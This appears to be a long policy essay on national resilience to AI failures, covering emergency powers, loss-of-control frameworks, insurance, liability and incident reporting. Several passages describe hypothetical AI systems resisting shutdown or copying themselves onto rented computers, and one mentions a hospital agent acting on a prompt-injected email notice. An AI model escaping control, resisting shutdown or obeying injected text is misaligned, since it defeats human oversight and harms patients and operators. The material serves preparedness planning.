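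In a national failure, a government may need to order AI systems isolated or restored. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, communications or the supply of money, and existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government used these powers in the act's first twenty years, so nobody knows how well they would work on an AI provider. They also wouldn't bind a data centre in Virginia. The US government has more reach, as it showed in June when it had two leading models withdrawn in one evening. But an order to restore a system is much harder to carry out than an order to shut it down, because engineers must first find the fault, and a legal order doesn't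 help them do that.

**Sharing computing capacity.** Suppose a country has three providers, each able to handle 100 units of work and normally handling 80. If one fails, demand stays at 240 units but capacity falls to 200. Essential services need 24 of those 240 units.

| Rule | Essential services receive | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 83% of what they need (200 ÷ 240) | 83% |
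| Essential services first | 100% | 81% (176 ÷ 216) |

Putting essential services first reduces service to everyone else by only about two percentage points, because essential services are a small part of the total. Identifying them is harder, because a provider may not be able to tell that a request comes from a hospital if it arrives through another company's software. Before an emergency, hospitals would therefore need to have specially marked accounts and to have tested the substitute model. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put urgent orders ahead of other customers' orders, including for ventilators in 2020. The same approach could in principle apply to computing.

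**Reaching the public and other governments.** A warning won't arrive if it depends on the system that failed. Britain can send an alert to every mobile phone in an area, but some customers on the Three network didn't receive the first national test in 2023, so the government should also use radio. If the failure affects other countries, dozens of governments may be calling the same few engineers at the provider. It would be quicker for one government to ask the questions and share the answers. The EU already has a network for this kind of coordination, EU-CyCLONe, which links the national authorities that manage large cyber crises.

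### Three plans compared

In a loss of control incident, human oversight fails to restrain an AI system that acts by itself. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection, that developers rehearse how to escalate a problem, and that governments protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting.

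A threshold would also help with ordinary failures. If officials had to meet whenever 20 hospitals lost the same AI system for an hour, they would not first have to argue about whether it was an emergency.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with what happens after detection, and only with catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It separates accidents from cases where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, such as a chain reaction among automated systems like the 2010 flash crash, the framework calls for a circuit-breaker that trips automatically and can be reset quickly. When an AI system resists, the framework calls for steps that people authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

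| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an AI system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic off switches; points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting up the national network | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down electricity and production |

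Each step up the table brings a response that causes more harm itself. Gruetzemacher expects a class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. A government should therefore use a response only if the damage it hopes to prevent is at least as large as the damage the response would cause.

The same reasoning applies to much smaller decisions. Suppose officials suspect that somebody has corrupted an AI system used in hospitals across the country. Shutting it down costs $200 million a day in cancelled treatment. Leaving a corrupted system running costs $1 billion a day. They should shut it down if the chance that it is corrupted is above

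$200 million ÷ $1 billion = 20%.

If good fallbacks at the hospitals cut the cost of a shutdown to $50 million a day, the threshold drops to 5%. Officials can then act earlier because weaker evidence is enough. Gruetzemacher makes this argument about catastrophes, saying that leaders who know society can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when it is needed.

Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the system. That is right for a share-trading program. For an ambulance dispatch system, disconnection is safe only if the fallback works, and an attacker who can trip the breaker could easily cause an outage. The framework leaves out detection, verification and most of the international side, all of which officials would need on the first morning of a failure.

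In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) discuss preparation that begins long before an emergency. They argue that controls on developers will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more organisations can do it, so society should also reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once many people have it. They compare this to road safety, where speed limits and public campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths without a ban on cars.

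One framework divides the measures into those that avoid an attack, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, a country can avoid some attacks through international justice agreements and better detection of intruders. It can defend itself with AI-enhanced security tools and networks for sharing information, and remedy the damage with spare infrastructure, rapid repair plans and compensation. Sorting measures this way helps reveal gaps. For example, a country that has spent its whole budget on detection will see that it has no measures to remedy damage. But the framework doesn't specify who should do what when an attack happens.

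| Proposal | Most useful part for a provider failure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Agreed thresholds and rehearsed escalation | Which threshold to choose |
| Gruetzemacher | Weighing the harm of a shutdown, and reducing it in advance | How to detect and confirm the problem |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Planning for repair and compensation as well as defence | Who is in charge, and with what powers |

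A government could combine these approaches without much conflict. It could prepare repairs and fallbacks now, set thresholds for when officials meet, and use the expected harm of a shutdown to decide how much evidence it needs before ordering one.

### Is planning for unknown failures guesswork?

Nobody knows which AI system will fail or how, so a plan for one scenario may be useless in another, and the money spent on it can't go to flood protection or hospital beds. For example, pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms or without ever having any, as happened with COVID-19.

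In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) accept that prediction doesn't work and suggest that governments instead ask which abilities would be useful in many different futures. They think Britain's risk assessment excludes the sort of surprise AI may bring, because it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it judges less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Officials can work through a case without knowing its probability. For example, they can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers today, which agency would be responsible, and what powers that agency would need.

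Their method has three steps:

1. Choose scenarios that differ as much as possible. They use four kinds of threat and vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations for each.
2. Rate each government ability in each scenario. Does it apply? Could the government use it in time? Does anything else do the same job? How well does it work, and what harm does it do to others?
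3. Pick the abilities that do well under the government's chosen rule, such as "useful in most scenarios and rarely harmful".

In a pilot, getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. This supports the reply to the guesswork objection, since a government would also want both abilities in a flood or a war. But when Mengesha and colleagues counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, getting institutions to work together qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

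General preparation is therefore the right place to start, but it won't be enough. A well-run crisis meeting can keep hospitals open while somebody else repairs the model, but the pilot suggests that abilities involving privately owned AI infrastructure are the least ready.

The pilot is weak evidence for any precise ranking. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, at most twice each, and mostly relied on their own judgement. All four kinds of threat they considered are extreme: attackers using AI for cyberattacks, attackers using it for biological weapons, loss of control, and a small group seizing power. A long outage at a popular provider isn't included. The choice of threats can affect which abilities are listed. In an earlier American planning effort, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, and the resulting list of abilities focused heavily on terrorism too.

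### Measuring how prepared a country is

Governments could also compare their preparedness with other countries'. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use straight away, such as emergency teams. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term work, such as training specialists and raising security standards. Since nobody can observe vulnerability or capacity directly, the framework uses measurable stand-ins.

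Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia. These are some of their findings on cyber risks:

| Group | Measure | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Population using the internet | 97.1% |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees reporting cyberattacks | 30.5%, against an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Coping capacity | National response centre | Open around the clock |
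| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies meeting required security practices | 15% in 2024 |
| Adaptive capacity | International Telecommunication Union's security ranking | Top tier |

The last two rows show why a single score would be misleading. Australia is in the top international tier for cybersecurity, yet 85% of its government bodies fall short of the country's own requirements. International rankings tend to credit countries for having laws, agencies and strategies, which are easier to measure than compliance. Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score because they had no standard for how much preparedness is enough. Some of their measures are also loose proxies. For example, they estimate the supply of security professionals from the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

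The prototype measures readiness for people misusing AI in cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so it would miss much of what matters when an AI system fails. Australia has reason to care about such failures, since the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost it more than A$1 billion. A version for AI-dependent services could add the share of hospitals that use the same provider and the share that have worked a full day without their AI systems. Neither figure appears to exist for any country, but a health ministry could collect both in a few months.

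### What governments have practised

Most published exercises have simulated attacks, often carried out with AI. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. The attackers in the scenario used AI as a tool.

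The two exercises behind CISA's playbook came closer, because the AI systems themselves were under attack. They showed that agencies and companies needed a clearer way to share information, but they did not show whether a hospital or a power company could keep operating without its AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that resilience measures are uneven and largely untested, and that judgement therefore still holds. However, Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a team challenge the results, which provides a sound basis for adding AI scenarios.

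*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies share the accident scenarios from their own safety analyses with governments, for use in response plans and exercises. Companies know better than governments how their systems might fail. But they also have an interest in choosing mild scenarios, so governments should add scenarios of their own.

An exercise is useful only if somebody acts on the results. In 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for a flu pandemic. It showed that the country couldn't cope with a severe one. By June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully acted on eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. A national AI exercise should therefore end by assigning each repair to a named official with a deadline, and the next exercise should begin by checking whether those repairs were made.

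### The encryption warning of December 2026

AI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and in the first week of December governments had to explain the danger to the public while hiding most of the details. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The episode was a good test of how governments talk about the failure of an AI system, even though no AI system had failed.

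| Date | Who spoke | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Its unreleased models have found a theoretical attack on newer, "post-quantum" encryption, meant to withstand future quantum computers |
| 2 December | The NSA | Owners of the most sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption |
| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | AI companies have found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
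| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research |
| 3 December | NIST | Post-quantum standards remain sound; organisations should speed up the move to them |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each found weaknesses separately and reported them to the US government |

On Monday the public heard about an attack on the new encryption, and by Wednesday the government was urging a faster move to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told network operators to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. By Saturday a US official was assuring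 people that "Bank accounts are not being drained" and that they did not need to hoard food.

Telling the government first made sense because replacing encryption takes years, and a published method would have helped attackers in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and that they were withholding their methods. The NSA and its partners consulted the companies before concluding there was no widespread threat.

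Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that official silence fed the panic. People relied instead on social media posts by well-connected insiders. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will now rush to replace their encryption, and cites the November air traffic failure as a warning about hurried network changes. Soghoian would prefer that the government brief independent cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak on its behalf, since many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

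The secrecy also protected less than it seemed to. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that the weakness probably affected a common type called 256-bit elliptic curves. A foreign intelligence service could do the same. If skilled attackers can already work out the likely target from the guidance, refusing to name it mainly withholds the information from ordinary companies. This is a reason to name the method, but not to publish how the attack works.

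Outside experts were little help in the meantime because they couldn't examine the discovery. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that weaknesses existed. The experts may still be right, since a mathematical weakness isn't always a practical attack.

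Britain's message was the clearest for ordinary people because it told them whether they had to act, which is what most of them wanted to know. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that people generally "should not worry about their bank account security". Reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the better encryption without their users doing anything. Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels and wouldn't name the affected methods either.

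Organisations got a less consistent message. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, the NSA urged some operators to speed up immediately, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline to the first half of 2027. Each timeline may be sensible for the systems concerned, but a hospital's IT manager who read all three couldn't tell which to follow. One joint notice could have set out the advice for each group, such as military networks, hospitals, small firms and the public.

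A government will have less freedom to stay quiet when an AI system gives wrong answers. It can withhold the attacker's method, but it has to name the affected product immediately so that the hospitals using it can switch it off. The NSA carefully worded a warning about a slow-moving danger. In the earlier Monday-morning example, officials would have only about an hour, so they should have most of the warning written in advance.

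### What households and local services can do

National campaigns already cover most of what a household would need. In November 2024 Sweden began sending every household the booklet *In case of crisis or war*, which advises people to prepare to manage on their own for at least a week. In March 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least 72 hours. Britain's *Prepare* website suggests bottled water, food that needs no cooking, a torch, and a battery-powered or wind-up radio.

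These campaigns are mainly about war, storms and power cuts. An AI failure would empty the taps or the shops only if it spread to water, electricity, transport or payments. Payments are probably the likeliest problem for most people, and in 2025 the Dutch central bank advised keeping €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child. For failures that affect only AI-dependent services, some cheap precautions would help more than tinned food:

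- a paper list of medicines, doses and important telephone numbers;
- a second way to pay, such as cash or a card from another bank;
- a way to reach the doctor and the pharmacy that doesn't involve an app or a chatbot;
- the habit of calling back on a known number, since fraudsters will send fake warnings.

Some people can't do much of this, perhaps because they have no spare money or depend on medical equipment at home. Local services have to plan for them. A council can keep a printed list of residents who would need a visit, and open a place where people can get help in person. Many Swiss towns have designated meeting points where residents can find information and make emergency calls when the telephone network is down. Clinics and pharmacies that use different AI systems can agree to take each other's urgent cases.

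Households should stock up gradually, before any warning. Suppose a shop holds three days' worth of normal sales, and after an alarming announcement every customer buys an extra week's food along with the day's shopping. Each customer buys eight times the usual amount, so the shop runs out after serving three-eighths of the day's customers. The announcement would then cause a food shortage even if the AI failure had not affected the food supply.

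## Should resilience be required by law, and by what kind of rule?

The law should require resilience where an AI failure would mostly hurt people other than the firm that could have prevented it. Customers and the public now bear much of that harm, although contracts, liability and insurance could in theory make the firm pay for it. The duty should depend on what an organisation uses AI for, rather than on its size or the power of the model. A duty based on use would still not fully cover models that many essential services share.

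### Why a sensible firm says no

Suppose a firm runs an AI system for ambulance dispatchers. A safeguard, such as a tested second system, would cost the firm $300,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%. A failure would cost the firm $2 million in refunds and lost business, and would cost society $20 million in total, including the firm's loss.

| | The firm | Society as a whole |
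|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | $2 million | $20 million |
| Yearly saving from the safeguard (4% of that cost) | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Result | $220,000 worse off | $500,000 better off |

The firm declines to buy the safeguard even if none of its managers is careless or greedy. A law requiring the purchase would leave society half a million dollars a year better off, after counting the firm's costs.

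The safeguard is worth its price only if a failure does more than $7.5 million of harm ($300,000 ÷ 4%). If a failure cost society $5 million, a law requiring the safeguard would waste $100,000 a year.

Connections between firms make the problem worse. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) borrows the term "security externality" from research on terrorism after 2001 to describe a danger that one firm's choices create for others. Suppose a failure would cost a hospital $10 million, and the same safeguard would save it $400,000 a year, which is more than the safeguard costs. If half of the hospital's failures start at a supplier, the safeguard prevents only half as many and saves $200,000, which is less than it costs. The hospital then won't buy it unless the supplier acts too, and the supplier may be waiting for its own suppliers.

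### Could contracts, liability or insurance do the job?

The dispatchers could ask for the safeguard in their contracts and offer to pay for it, as large banks do. Most customers have less bargaining power, and model providers' standard terms give them little protection. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's business terms, which limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other leading developers offer similar terms. Under such terms, a clinic that pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million in a failure could recover at most 3% of its loss. Even large companies accept these terms because they have only a handful of providers to choose from. The patient waiting for the ambulance has no contract in which to ask for the safeguard.

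Liability law could reach the harm to that patient. If the firm had to pay for everything, it would save $800,000 a year and buy the safeguard without being told to. It doesn't even have to pay for everything. It will buy once a failure costs it more than $7.5 million, which means paying for about 31% of the $18 million that falls on others:

($7.5 million − $2 million) ÷ $18 million ≈ 31%.

That is a modest share, but claimants may not recover it. In Britain, the law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, cited by CSIS. An injured person therefore has to prove negligence, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, though a revised EU law on defective products does cover software. Courts in common-law countries usually reject negligence claims for purely financial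 losses when the claimant had no contract with the firm. A firm with $3 million in assets also can't pay $18 million, so the threat of a claim larger than its assets doesn't change its behaviour.

### What insurers can and can't enforce

Insurers have enforced safety before. American fire insurers founded the body that drafts the country's fire codes, and CSIS wants insurance to play a similar role in AI. If the dispatch firm were liable for the full $20 million and insured against it, a fair premium would be $1 million a year without the safeguard (5% × $20 million) and $200,000 with it. The $800,000 discount would more than cover the cost of the safeguard.

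This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium with or without the safeguard, and the firm would gain nothing by spending $300,000. The law must also already make the firm pay for the harm to others. If the firm insured only its own $2 million loss, its discount would be $80,000, the same amount that was too small to persuade it before.

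Many American insurers are meanwhile preparing to exclude AI losses from their general policies. Until recently, these policies covered such losses because they did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI", as *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains. In July 2025 the company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers published forms that exclude claims "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 an insurance marketplace had found 4,078 state filing records for such exclusions, of which 2,369 were already in force. A builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole job.

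Those figures count filings rather than policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says insurers are still deciding how broad their exclusions will be. AIG obtained approval for one but says it has no current plans to use it. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

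*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats to AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and sorts each pairing by whether insurers publicly say they cover the threat, say they exclude it, or leave coverage unclear. Coverage for prompt injection can be unclear. A cyber policy may pay for "unauthorized access" to a computer, but the attacker in the hospital example only emailed a notice to a shared mailbox, and the hospital's own agent acted on it. The study relied largely on marketing material and press reports, so its results don't predict which claims insurers would pay.

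CSIS considers the failure of a widely used model the one truly new problem for insurers. An insurer might cover 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $20 million in a typical year, and more than $40 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand. If all the hospitals use one model and fail together, it pays $2 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. The average yearly payout is the same, but few insurers could survive paying $2 billion at once. CSIS therefore proposes that government cover the very largest losses, after insurers and the AI industry have paid the first layers.

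Two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think these worries are exaggerated. They expect a market for AI insurance to develop as one did for cyberattacks, and specialist insurers already offer cover of up to $50 million. But cyber insurance is an awkward model for anyone who wants insurers to improve security. A study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, discussed by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and only weakly enforced their security requirements.

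Making insurance compulsory wouldn't necessarily help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a broad mandate could start a race to the bottom, in which insurers charge too little, make only a limited effort to assess risk and add many exclusions. A firm could satisfy the law with a cheap policy that covers very little. Insurance is more useful as a supplement to a legal duty, because an insurer that can see the results of required tests can use them to set its price.

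### Fixed measures or required results?

A prescriptive rule might require a pharmacy to keep two pharmacists on duty and a second AI provider under contract. With an outcome-based rule, the pharmacy might have to check every urgent prescription within an hour, even when its AI system is down, but could decide how to do so.

| | Prescriptive rule | Outcome-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector checks | Whether the measure is in place | Whether the service meets the limit in a test |
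| Main advantage | A small firm knows exactly what to do | Firms can find cheaper or better methods |
| How a firm can comply and still fail | Its two providers rent machines from the same cloud company | It tests on a quiet day and fails on a busy one |
| How it ages | Badly, if the technology changes | Well, if the service still matters |

To enforce an outcome-based rule, a regulator has to make firms show in a drill that they can achieve the required outcome. Past performance isn't enough evidence because serious failures are rare. A firm with a 5% yearly chance of failure has a 77% chance of getting through five years without one (0.95⁵), compared with 95% for a firm with a 1% yearly chance, so a clean five-year record barely distinguishes the two.

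American experience with ordinary cybersecurity suggests that voluntary goals aren't enough. In 2014 NIST published a framework that set desired results and left the methods to infrastructure operators. MITRE found that a decade of voluntary adoption hadn't produced a common minimum across sectors. The sectors with a history of security regulation, such as electricity, had made the most progress. This is a correlation, and governments may have regulated those sectors first because the sectors were better organised or had more money. It is still some evidence against relying on guidance alone.

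The best rules would probably combine a required result for the service with a few fixed measures that nearly every operator needs and an inspector can check in minutes. Keeping logs is a good candidate, since investigators can't recreate them after an attack.

### Who should have the duty?

Existing laws assign duties based on an organisation's size, the computing power used to train a model, or membership of an essential sector. All three are proxies for what matters, the cost that falls on other people, which is $18 million in the first example. MITRE argues that requirements should target whatever creates or raises the risk, rather than cover a whole sector or company.

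Under its method, a government first identifies the sectors that depend on AI, then the functions within them that AI makes possible, and then which of those functions could, if disrupted, seriously harm public health, the economy or national security. It decides which software or equipment needs protection only after these steps. MITRE admits that any cut-off is partly arbitrary, and suggests the thresholds the government already uses to define critical infrastructure. The table compares this approach with the simpler ones.

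| Case | 50 or more staff | Very capable model | Essential service | Risky use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher with 20 staff uses a small model to rank emergency calls | No duty | No duty | Duty | Duty |
| A waterworks with 200 staff uses a small model to set chemical doses | Duty | No duty | Duty | Duty |
| A large hospital's canteen plans menus with AI | Duty | No duty | Duty | No duty |
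| An advertising agency with 2,000 staff writes slogans with AI | Duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| A leading developer's model writes routine notes at 300 hospitals | Duty | Duty | Perhaps no duty for the developer | No duty |

The risky-use test gives the most sensible answer in the first four cases, but it takes more work to apply, because somebody has to examine each use and firms will describe their uses as harmless. A list of essential organisations is quicker to draw up. MITRE notes that such a list helped the US government decide quickly whom to talk to in 2013, but didn't show where to improve security. Regulators could use the list to decide which organisations must examine their own uses, and then check a sample of the answers.

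The fifth case is harder because losing a note-writing tool is a nuisance for one hospital, but could delay treatment across a country if 300 hospitals lost it on the same morning. MITRE recognises that widely used models can spread disruption far beyond any single use. A provider should therefore have duties of its own once enough essential services depend on it, even if each uses it for something minor. A model's capability is again a poor guide to which providers should have these duties, since a cheap, older model may have more hospital customers than the newest one.

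### What reporting duties can learn from aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly crashed. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. Without a system for warning other hospitals, the fake clinic notice that a clerk deletes at one hospital on Monday could cause harm at another on Tuesday.

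The American aviation regulator, the FAA, began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA still runs the system for the FAA and keeps the reports confidential, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes. NASA removes names, and people who report get some protection from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, according to CSIS.

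EU aviation rules combine this approach with mandatory reporting. They include both a mandatory and a voluntary scheme, remove identities from reports, and protect people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) takes this as evidence that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis, who applies a similar argument to AI and also proposes that independent bodies investigate incidents.

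Pilots value protection from punishment because the FAA can ground them, but an AI company that faces no penalty has nothing to gain from a promise of leniency. A voluntary scheme for reporting near misses therefore works best alongside a compulsory one for serious incidents, with penalties for hiding them. CSIS recommends having both kinds of scheme.

Voluntary reports probably wouldn't let insurers estimate how often AI systems fail, although CSIS also hopes they would. NASA cautions that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Insurers would need reports from the compulsory track and a count of how many organisations use each kind of system.

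Investigators want detailed incident reports, but firms fear giving away trade secrets or customers' data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that standard reports should use broad categories instead of free text, with more detail available when investigators need to reproduce an attack or a court needs evidence. Categories alone would give too little detail to learn from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools, all of which investigators need to find a cause. An operator could send the logs to a small investigating body, which would publish only the lesson.

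**Speed and accuracy.** A quick warning can be worth sending even though it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a warning leads 200 hospitals to spend two hours each checking their booking agents, which takes 400 hours in total. If the attack is real and would have reached 20 of them, and each avoids the 100 hours of rechecking in the earlier example, the warning saves 2,000 hours. It is therefore worth sending if it has more than a 20% chance of being right, even without counting the benefit to patients. For this reason, the law should not punish an honest early report that turns out to be mistaken.

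*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, and it lists the proper scope of compulsory reporting as an unsolved question. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of governance arrangements, tests whether a reporting scheme operates in practice by checking whether authorities have published records of specific incidents they received or handled. A regulator could also publish how many operators changed something because of a warning.

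### Objections to compulsion

Because the $300,000 safeguard is a fixed cost, it takes 0.3% of revenue at a firm with $100 million in sales but 10% at one with $3 million. Some small firms would close or stop using AI, and their customers would move to a few large ones, increasing dependence on those suppliers. Placing the duty on whoever can meet it most cheaply is better than exempting small firms completely, because a small dispatcher may handle a whole county's emergency calls. A supplier that builds the safeguard once for 1,000 clinics spends $300 per clinic. Where no supplier can do this, government could pay the $220,000 that the firm would lose. The public would still gain, because the benefit to society doesn't depend on who pays.

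A more serious danger is that firms could comply only on paper, for example by filing a continuity plan that nobody has tested. CSIS says that Illinois and New York require the largest AI developers to have outside audits but set no standards for the auditors' independence. Developers could choose friendly reviewers and file the results. CSIS prefers Connecticut's approach, in which the state will license the organisations that verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored CSIS's research, so the case for licensing needs support from other sources.

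Some versions of the idea also reward firms with protection from lawsuits. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that a verified developer or user isn't liable for the harms the verification covered, unless there was strong evidence of misconduct or concealment. That could reduce the share of outside losses the firm expects to pay to below 31%, the level at which it would buy the safeguard out of self-interest. The verification would have to be good enough to make up for this weaker incentive, which favors a live test of the fallback because it is harder to fake than a document.

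Technical rules also become outdated quickly. CSIS observes that American cybersecurity laws were often obsolete by the time Congress passed them, or covered only narrow areas, and that insurers moved faster. This is a good argument against writing a particular filter or model size into a statute. A requirement that urgent calls get through is less likely to become outdated, because people will still need ambulances after today's models are replaced. Legislators can put the required result in the law and leave the methods to standards that expire unless a regulator renews them.

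Reports can help attackers too. A report on a successful prompt injection may contain text that works on every product built on the same model. Regulators should keep such text out of public reports and share it with the provider and with operators who can test for it. CSIS thinks the risk of helping attackers is mostly a problem for ordinary cybersecurity, because a criminal can't use the news that an AI system invented a medical code, but that reasoning applies only to accidents.

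### Is the money better spent on prevention?

A dollar spent on fallbacks can't also pay for guarding model weights or testing models before release. Fallbacks are also worth less when prevention makes failures rarer. In the dispatch example, a fallback that halves the damage from a failure is worth $500,000 a year to society if the chance of failure is 5%, but only $100,000 if prevention has cut that chance to 1%. People who trust prevention therefore have a reason to spend less on resilience.

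Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that additional spending should nevertheless go to resilience more often than it does now. Developers' safety policies concentrate on testing models and deciding when to release them, with little on how companies and governments would act together after a failure. Resilience is also a public good that markets will undersupply, because a few organisations pay for it while everyone benefits.

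Mengesha's argument is about where extra effort would do the most good, given how much already goes into prevention. It doesn't claim that resilience matters more overall. Mengesha accepts that prevention "continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk", since nobody can recover from human extinction.

The paper proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios. Each would name the event that would make it act, the action it would take and the resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two model providers that each plan to send their customers to the other. Firms have reasons to keep their plans vague, so Mengesha suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The paper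 doesn't estimate what the registry would cost or how much harm it would prevent, so its claim about the next dollar is plausible but unproven.

Jackson makes a more commercial case. What countries and firms finally gain from AI depends on its benefits minus the cost of accidents and misuse, but they usually treat AI as a race to build the best system first. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up gets advanced AI later than the leader but eventually overtakes it, because managing risk slightly better keeps the runner-up's costs 5% lower.

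How soon this happens depends on how large the costs are. In the table, which uses invented numbers, both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the runner-up starts two years late.

| Leader's yearly cost from AI incidents | Leader's net gain | Runner-up's net gain | When the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 360 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 4.4 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | It is ahead as soon as it starts |

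Resilience gives a country a decisive advantage only if incidents destroy most of what AI produces. Jackson describes the incidents seen so far as relatively modest, which puts the present closest to the first row. As a source of national advantage, resilience is therefore a hedge against a worse future, and a fairly cheap one if a country can cut its costs by more than 5%. A law would still be needed, because a country may gain from resilient dispatchers and hospitals while each firm in it loses $220,000 a year by paying for them.

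Many operators have little choice between prevention and resilience because they can't protect their provider's systems. Developers and governments can do much more to prevent failures, and governments must fund both prevention and resilience from one budget. The law could therefore require mainly prevention from developers and mainly fallbacks from essential services.
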